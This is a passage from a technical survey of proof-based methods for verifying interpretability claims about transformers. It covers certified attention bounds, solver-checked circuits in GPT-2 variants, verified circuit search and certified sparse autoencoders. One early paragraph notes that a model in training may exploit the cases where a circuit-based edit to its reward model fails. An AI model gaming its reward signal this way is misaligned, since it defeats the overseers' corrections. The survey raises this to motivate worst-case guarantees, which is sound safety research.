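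A researcher who helped develop the skip-trigram account accepted the example but drew a different lesson. He compared attention scores to the binding affinities of proteins, where a strong binder can block a weaker one. A complete list of affinities is still a correct description, and it can predict what happens in unusual mixtures. His main concern was whether models will be safe outside the data researchers had studied, so he worried more about explanations that are true only on a narrow distribution than about global ones with gaps. He had once studied arithmetic in language models using only arithmetic expressions, and a promising account failed when he returned to the full training data, because the components were often mainly doing other things.

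The two positions are closer than they first appear. The author also recommended using data to help work out what a network does and to separate useful behaviour from bugs. A commenter from Redwood Research mostly agreed that studying a real model on a narrow task may be no better than training a toy model on that task. He added that researchers should still be able to explain strange behaviour on a narrow set of inputs, though the explanation will probably need to refer to a broader set.

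The discussion is about which inputs an explanation should cover, whereas the worst-case tests measure how reliably it holds on the inputs it does cover. The IOI circuit fails on ordinary sentences from its own template, so restricting the explanation to that template doesn't remove the failures. The wider standard can be worth the effort, since reading the letter models' weights made it possible to predict a weakness on rare training strings and, at least for the two-layer model, behaviour on strings absent from its training data.

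Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that an explanation used for safety guarantees has to cover all inputs, because optimisation tends to find the exceptions. If researchers edit a reward model (a network that scores another model's behaviour during training) on the basis of a circuit, the model in training may find the cases where the edit fails. Bushnaq and colleagues share the concern but think a standard can also be too strict. An optimiser with unlimited freedom can combine many tiny effects in almost unused parts of a network, and requiring explanations to withstand this could rule out short descriptions that are right in nearly every case. Bushnaq and colleagues set no firm threshold, but suggest requiring robustness to the changes researchers expect to make, on the inputs they care about.

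## Circuits certified over a declared set of inputs

A search can't rule out a worse input than the ones it finds, so researchers in 2026 tried to prove claims about parts of pretrained language models for every input in a set. They had to keep these sets small. One group let the embeddings of a sentence vary by a tiny amount, and another researcher used a fixed list of 1,280 prompts.

### Three queries about attention

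In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues start from a single input and let every coordinate of every token embedding change by up to a radius $\epsilon$. They then ask whether an observation about a head's attention on the original input must hold everywhere in that region. They use three queries:

- Does the same source, or the same set of $k$ sources, keep the highest attention weight?
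- Do certain chosen sources together keep a weight of at least $\tau$?
- What range can the entropy of the weights cover?

The entropy, $-\sum_j a_j \log a_j$, measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is 0 if one source gets all the weight and highest if all sources get equal weight.

The second query asks for a minimum-weight bound, but with a low threshold. For a single source among eight tokens, Zhang and colleagues usually set $\tau$ to 0.2, while equal weights would give each token 0.125. A head can therefore pass while giving four fifths of its attention to other sources.

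To answer the queries about mass and entropy, they first find a lower and an upper limit for each weight separately, then use the fact that the weights must sum to 1. In their example, source 1 has a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, source 2 between 0.3 and 0.5, and source 3 between 0.2 and 0.4. If each weight could vary independently, sources 1 and 2 could both be at 0.5, so source 1 might not lead. But the three lower limits sum to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and source 1 leads source 2 by 0.2.

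That example is extreme because it leaves the weights no freedom. Suppose instead that the ranges for sources 1, 2 and 3 are 0.45 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5, and 0.15 to 0.3. The lower limits sum to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to distribute. Even if source 2 gets all of it, its weight is only 0.4, still 0.05 below source 1's. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 also helps with the second query. The lower limits of sources 1 and 2 guarantee them a joint weight of only 0.65, but source 3 can take at most 0.3, so they must have at least 0.7.

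If the question is only which single source comes first, there is no need to bound the weights, because the softmax keeps the scores in the same order. Let $\Delta$ be a competitor's score minus the top source's score, and let $\alpha_k$, between −1 and 1, be the change in coordinate $k$ as a share of $\epsilon$. In the first layer of a model with no normalisation before attention, $\Delta$ is exactly quadratic in these changes:

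$$\Delta(\alpha) = c + \sum_k g_k\alpha_k + \sum_{k,l} H_{kl}\,\alpha_k\alpha_l$$

With $H$ symmetric, its largest value is at most

$$c + \sum_k |g_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + \sum_{k<l} 2|H_{kl}|$$

If this is negative for every competitor, the top source stays on top throughout the region. The two scores share a destination, so subtracting them before taking the bound lets part of the perturbation's effect cancel. In a small synthetic model at a radius of 0.02, Zhang and colleagues certified the top source in 68.8% of cases. Their attacks also failed to displace it in 68.8% of cases, so the worst-case rate is practically known there. CROWN, a standard verification method that replaces the products in the scores with linear bounds, certified 33.8%.

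### The duplicate-token heads

The published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small includes *duplicate-token heads*, which attend from the second occurrence of a name to the first. Two of them are in the first layer, heads 0.1 and 0.10 (layer 0, heads 1 and 10). Zhang and colleagues checked both on 60 prompts, with the second occurrence as the destination:

| Head | Expected pattern on the original prompt | Certified, radius 0.0005 | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.002 |
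|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

The 1.7% is a single prompt. At 0.002, they couldn't certify any of the four heads they compared on any prompt.

The attention may be stable even without a certificate, because GPT-2 normalises its vectors before attention, which loosens the bound. The comparison includes no attacks on these 60 prompts, but indirect evidence suggests that the attention can change in many of the cases where head 0.1 wasn't certified. Across all twelve first-layer heads, on five other inputs, Zhang and colleagues certified the top source in 70.2% of cases at 0.001, and it survived attack in 72.7%, so the bound is usually not far off in this layer. Attacking head 0.1 on the 60 prompts would test this directly.

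Even a real failure may be minor. If a head gives one source an attention weight of 0.41 and another 0.40, a tiny shift can reverse their order and hardly change what the head copies. Head 0.1 shows the expected pattern on only 36 of the original prompts, so near-ties may be common. The gap between the top two weights on each prompt would help distinguish near-ties from large shifts in attention.

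A certificate of stability also doesn't show what a head is for. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 both keep their top sources on all 60 prompts at 0.001 and on 54 at 0.002, which is better than either duplicate-token head. A head that always read from a fixed position would also do very well on this test.

In a pruning experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a two-head model with 1,218 parameters on a task that requires attention to follow a marked token. At a radius of 0.02, they could certify the top source in 97% of cases for one head and 72% for the other. The more often certified head was less useful because its attention hardly followed the token. They then used the certificates to choose which head to remove, across 20 training seeds. At a radius of 0.05, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5%, compared with 78.5% when they removed the head with the smaller gradient.

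The results also depend on the prompts. At a radius of 0.002, Zhang and colleagues could not certify head 0.10's top source on any of the IOI prompts, but they could certify it in 73% of cases on 30 prompts whose last token repeats the first.

### Which certificates are proofs

Beyond the first layer, the input to a head has already passed through attention, an MLP and normalisation. If each layer is bounded in turn, the errors compound, as they did in the shortest proofs about models that find the maximum of a list. In a four-layer synthetic model, this approach certified 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth.

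Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate all the earlier layers at once with a linear function around the original input, and add an allowance for the approximation error. For a proof, the allowance must be at least as large as the largest error in the region, which is very hard to calculate. They estimate that error from 30 sampled points and multiply the result by a safety factor.

At a radius of 0.001, the share of cases in which they certify the top source falls further behind the share that survives attack:

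| Model and layer | Certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer (one input) | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 13.5% | 83.1% |

For the deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues claim too much when they state that all their certified results are sound, meaning that no certificate can be false. With a safety factor of 1.5, an attack changed GPT-2's next-word prediction on two inputs that they had certified. Raising the factor to 2 removed both contradictions and lowered the certified share at 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

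With the larger factor, 450 tests of the models' outputs (150 inputs at three radii each) produced no contradiction. The failures that led to this factor came from the same experiment. Even with 150 fresh random inputs and a perfect attack, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%.

They also have a fully proved allowance. In the four-layer model, the sampled allowance is never more than 1.33% of the proved one, and they take this as a sign that the sampled value is safe. But an estimate far below a proved upper limit can still be smaller than the true error. If we can prove only that an error is below 100, it could be 50, and an estimate of 1 would be too low. Using the proved allowance would make the certificates valid, but it is at least 75 times larger, so few certificates would probably remain.

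First-layer results don't need the sampled allowance, but some of the published figures are still hard to accept. Zhang and colleagues report that, at a radius of 0.005 in GPT-2 small, they certified the attention mass in 85.4% of cases and an attack broke it in 55.2%. A valid certificate rules out a successful attack, so these shares can't total more than 100%, yet as reported at least 40% of cases have both a certificate and a counterexample. The certified entropy range, 0.229, is also narrower than the range the attack reached, 0.269. Perhaps the two calculations used different thresholds or perturbed different vectors. The top-source rates, which the duplicate-token result relies on, don't conflict with the attacks in this way.

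Another oddity is that three methods certify only between 0.2% and 9.6% of GPT-2 cases at a radius of 0.005. Any method should certify at least an eighth, because the first of the eight positions can attend only to itself, so its top source can never change. Unless the researchers counted the first position as a failure, the calculation seems to have let positions attend to later ones, which GPT-2 doesn't allow. If the test of the duplicate-token heads also allowed this, its results describe attention slightly different from the model's own.

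### What a perturbed embedding means

A radius of 0.001 is difficult to relate to text. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small text classifier, to its nearest neighbour, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest distance is 0.030 and the median is 0.106. They use radii from 0.001 to 0.002, so the region around a sentence contains no other sentence.

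A certificate for BERT-tiny thus doesn't cover replacing a word. It is relevant to an attacker who can feed arbitrary vectors into the model, or to prompt tuning, which trains input vectors directly. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the radius only on BERT-tiny's vocabulary, and GPT-2's embeddings may have a different scale, so it isn't clear how large a perturbation of 0.0005 is for the duplicate-token heads. The certificates don't cover changing a drink to a necklace, the kind of change that exposed failures of the IOI circuit.

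Zhang and colleagues also tried a region that does contain different sentences. It includes five paraphrases of equal length and every mixture of their embeddings, and its width was up to 3,500 times the radius used for BERT-tiny. In three such regions, they certified the top source at 43–57% of the positions for one head and 0–57% for the other. Most points in the region aren't sentences, so a failure may come from a mixture that no text can produce. To check only the five paraphrases, one could run the model on them.

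### Checking a circuit with a solver

Neel Somani, an independent researcher, uses lists of actual prompts in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. Each circuit must either close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it, or choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. The claims concern only the choice between the two candidates, so they would hold even if another token had a higher logit than both.

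Somani checks the claims with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. A researcher gives it a description of the circuit and the negation of the claim. If the solver finds suitable values, they are a counterexample. If there are none, the claim holds throughout the declared domain. The four properties are:

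- **Equivalence.** On every input, the circuit makes the same choice as a short symbolic program.
- **Invariance.** The choice stays the same when the input changes in ways that the researcher has declared irrelevant.
- **Edge necessity.** For every connection in the circuit, there is an input on which setting that connection to zero changes the choice.
- **Robustness.** The choice survives any change of up to $\epsilon$ in each coordinate of the final residual stream vector.

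The initial test used a Transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task. The quote circuit has three connections and the bracket circuit has six, and both have all four properties at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Running the circuit on all 128 inputs would have been enough to establish equivalence, as Somani acknowledges. It would not have been enough for robustness, which covers infinitely many perturbations.

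When Somani trained the small model again, the robustness check returned "unknown" for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, although no perturbation was found that changed a choice. The proof method couldn't handle a perturbation that crossed between two branches of the model's normalisation step, and removing normalisation solved the problem.

In a separate experiment, the solver found a mismatch between a short program and an existing quote-tracking circuit, although the two had agreed on every example used to select the program. Somani trained a small network to stand in for the circuit and used the solver to compare the network with the program. The solver returned the three-token input `! " !`, for which the program gives a double quotation mark and both the network and the original circuit give a single one.

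### Finding an exact circuit in a larger model

The larger experiment uses a variant of GPT-2 small. Somani replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which can give sources a weight of exactly zero, replaced the MLP's activation function, and removed normalisation. These changes make the model easier to encode for a solver, but they raised its loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.206.

Somani first tried to find circuits in this model. In each round, an automatic search selected circuits on one set of prompts, and Somani then tested them once on new prompts:

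| Prompts used for selection | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In every round, one of the two circuits made at least one error, although all of these circuits would look excellent on average. The bracket circuit that got all 512 right has 340 connections and includes all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplifies the attention.

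An exact bracket circuit with fewer than 144 heads may exist, because Somani didn't try every possible circuit and the last round of the search prioritised the worst-case margin over small size, which favours larger circuits. But the two tasks require almost the same procedure, and the quote circuit from the same round has only 17 connections. Somani concludes that the difference comes from how the model distributes the two behaviours.

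### Proving a claim about a constructed circuit

Somani then built a circuit for the quote task that a solver could check. The declared domain is the 1,280 prompts from the last round, half for each kind of quotation mark. Two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0, no longer calculate scores from queries and keys. Instead, a fixed program chooses their sources from the identities and positions of the tokens. Somani trained only the value and output weights of these two heads and froze everything else. Head 9.0 turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections:

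$$\text{embeddings} \to \text{first MLP} \to \text{head 7.11} \to \text{logits}$$

The circuit has all four properties on the declared domain. For each prompt, the program determines which sources the head reads from, so the rest is arithmetic with exact fractions. The complete check took 67 seconds, and the solver spent almost none of that time searching.

Robustness also becomes simple without normalisation. Suppose the right candidate $y$ leads the other candidate $t$ by a margin $m$, and their unembedding vectors are $u_y$ and $u_t$. A change of at most $\epsilon$ per coordinate can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon\sum_k|u_{y,k}-u_{t,k}|$, so the choice is safe as long as

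$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{\sum_k |u_{y,k}-u_{t,k}|}$$

The smallest such limit over the 1,280 prompts is 0.01515. This is an exact worst case, but only for changes to the vector just before the logits. It doesn't cover new prompts, and Somani found that the circuit fails on a short input outside the domain.

The proof is about the constructed circuit and doesn't show that the original head 7.11 followed the program. Somani accepted a program if it led to the right choices, even if its attention differed from the original head's. This criterion is sensible for building a circuit, since very different attention patterns can solve the same task, as the bracket-matching networks showed, but it makes the programs weak evidence about what the original heads did. In the small model, the positions that the programs read from overlapped with those of the original heads by 69–88%.

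The larger model also has another way to do the task. Before any replacement, Somani removed heads 7.11 and 9.0, and the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. The finished model got the same number right without its two program heads. Training didn't create this backup route, because the other weights were frozen, but the proof doesn't describe it. Editing the verified circuit to change how the model closes quotations might therefore hardly change its answers.

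### Searching with a proof at every step

Somani built a circuit because the search kept producing inexact ones. Hadad and colleagues make the proof part of the search. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, each only if a verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays close to the full model.

They define closeness in two ways. Let $f_G$ be the full model and $f_C$ the circuit, with the components outside it, $\overline{C}$, set to values $v$. An *input-robust* circuit uses fixed values $v$ and must stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model for every input $z$ in a continuous region $Z$:

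$$\forall z \in Z:\quad \|f_C(z \mid \overline{C}=v) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

A *patching-robust* circuit must stay within the tolerance on certain fixed inputs $x_j$, whatever values the outside components could take on inputs from $Z$:

$$\forall v \text{ reachable from } Z:\quad \|f_C(x_j \mid \overline{C}=v) - f_G(x_j)\| \le \delta$$

The second definition addresses a weakness of sampled worst cases, which depend on the patch inputs the researcher happens to draw. Hadad and colleagues check either property by joining the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then using an existing verifier to bound the difference between the model's output and the circuit's.

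They also show that "minimal" can mean several things for a circuit. In a toy example, a model combines six components by exclusive or, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The model's output always equals the input bit $x_2$. Three of the components compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$ again. These three form a correct circuit because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ alone, which is also correct. A circuit can therefore pass a test that removes components one at a time and still be three times as large as necessary. Somani's edge necessity similarly tests connections one at a time, and Somani doesn't claim that the quote circuit is the smallest possible.

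The problem can't arise if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Under monotonicity, if removing two components together is harmless, removing only one of them is harmless too, so testing components one at a time would already have shown that the circuit could be smaller. The toy example isn't monotonic, since adding one copy of $x_1$ to the correct circuit $x_2$ breaks it. Attention heads that cancel each other could cause the same problem in a Transformer.

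Stronger guarantees require more checks. For a network with $n$ components, a single pass takes about $n$ checks, and repeating passes until no single component can be removed takes up to about $n^2$. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that could mean thousands of proofs. Verifiers also often use approximations that can fail to prove a true statement. The search then keeps a component it could have removed, so the resulting circuit may be minimal only with respect to what the verifier can prove.

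Hadad and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and report that tiny perturbations break the circuits that sampling-based methods find. The experiments don't show whether the method is practical for attention in language models, where the softmax and the products between queries and keys make verification harder.

### Certifying a readable stand-in for a model

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff bound the error of the networks that researchers often use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. Their result is narrower than the title, which suggests a proof that interpretability must fail. One such network, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the residual stream from a small number of active features. Another, the transcoder, reproduces the output of an MLP in a similar way. Researchers label the features and use the active ones to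 describe what the model is doing.

Ladner and Althoff first attacked these descriptions with paraphrases. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, measuring overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, so only eight or nine of the 20 features remained. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two features. The overlaps for GPT-2's transcoder were higher, at 0.70 and 0.38.

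Some of these failures come from the underlying models, which can also respond differently to a paraphrase. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the next-word prediction in 21% of cases. To separate the two sources of failure, Ladner and Althoff give the stand-in and the part it replaces the same internal state. A verifier then bounds the largest difference between their outputs over a set of such states. In GPT-2, both this proven upper bound and the largest difference that attacks found grow in the later layers, so the trend isn't just a result of loose proofs.

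Training the autoencoder with the verifier in mind reduced the proved upper limit by about 90% in the layer studied. Yet only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proved to survive every change in the set. A stand-in can follow the model closely and still give an unstable description if the model's own internal state is unstable.

The guarantees depend on how Ladner and Althoff choose the set of internal states. Ideally, this set would contain every state that the declared paraphrases can produce. Verifiers can't yet propagate such a set through the whole model, so at each layer Ladner and Althoff run sampled inputs and take the smallest convex region that contains the resulting states. This region can miss states that other inputs produce. For example, a layer that squares its input maps both −1 and 1 to 1, so a region built from those two samples contains only 1 and misses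 the 0 that an input of 0 produces. Each proof is valid for its region but doesn't yet cover every paraphrase.

Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by proving that the outputs of each block of layers stay inside the region assumed for the next block. Their regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five in the sixth layer of GPT-2. They also don't certify any attention patterns. They consider attention easier to interpret than the MLPs because one can see which tokens it connects, but this view is hard to accept in general given the bracket-matching networks with uniform attention.
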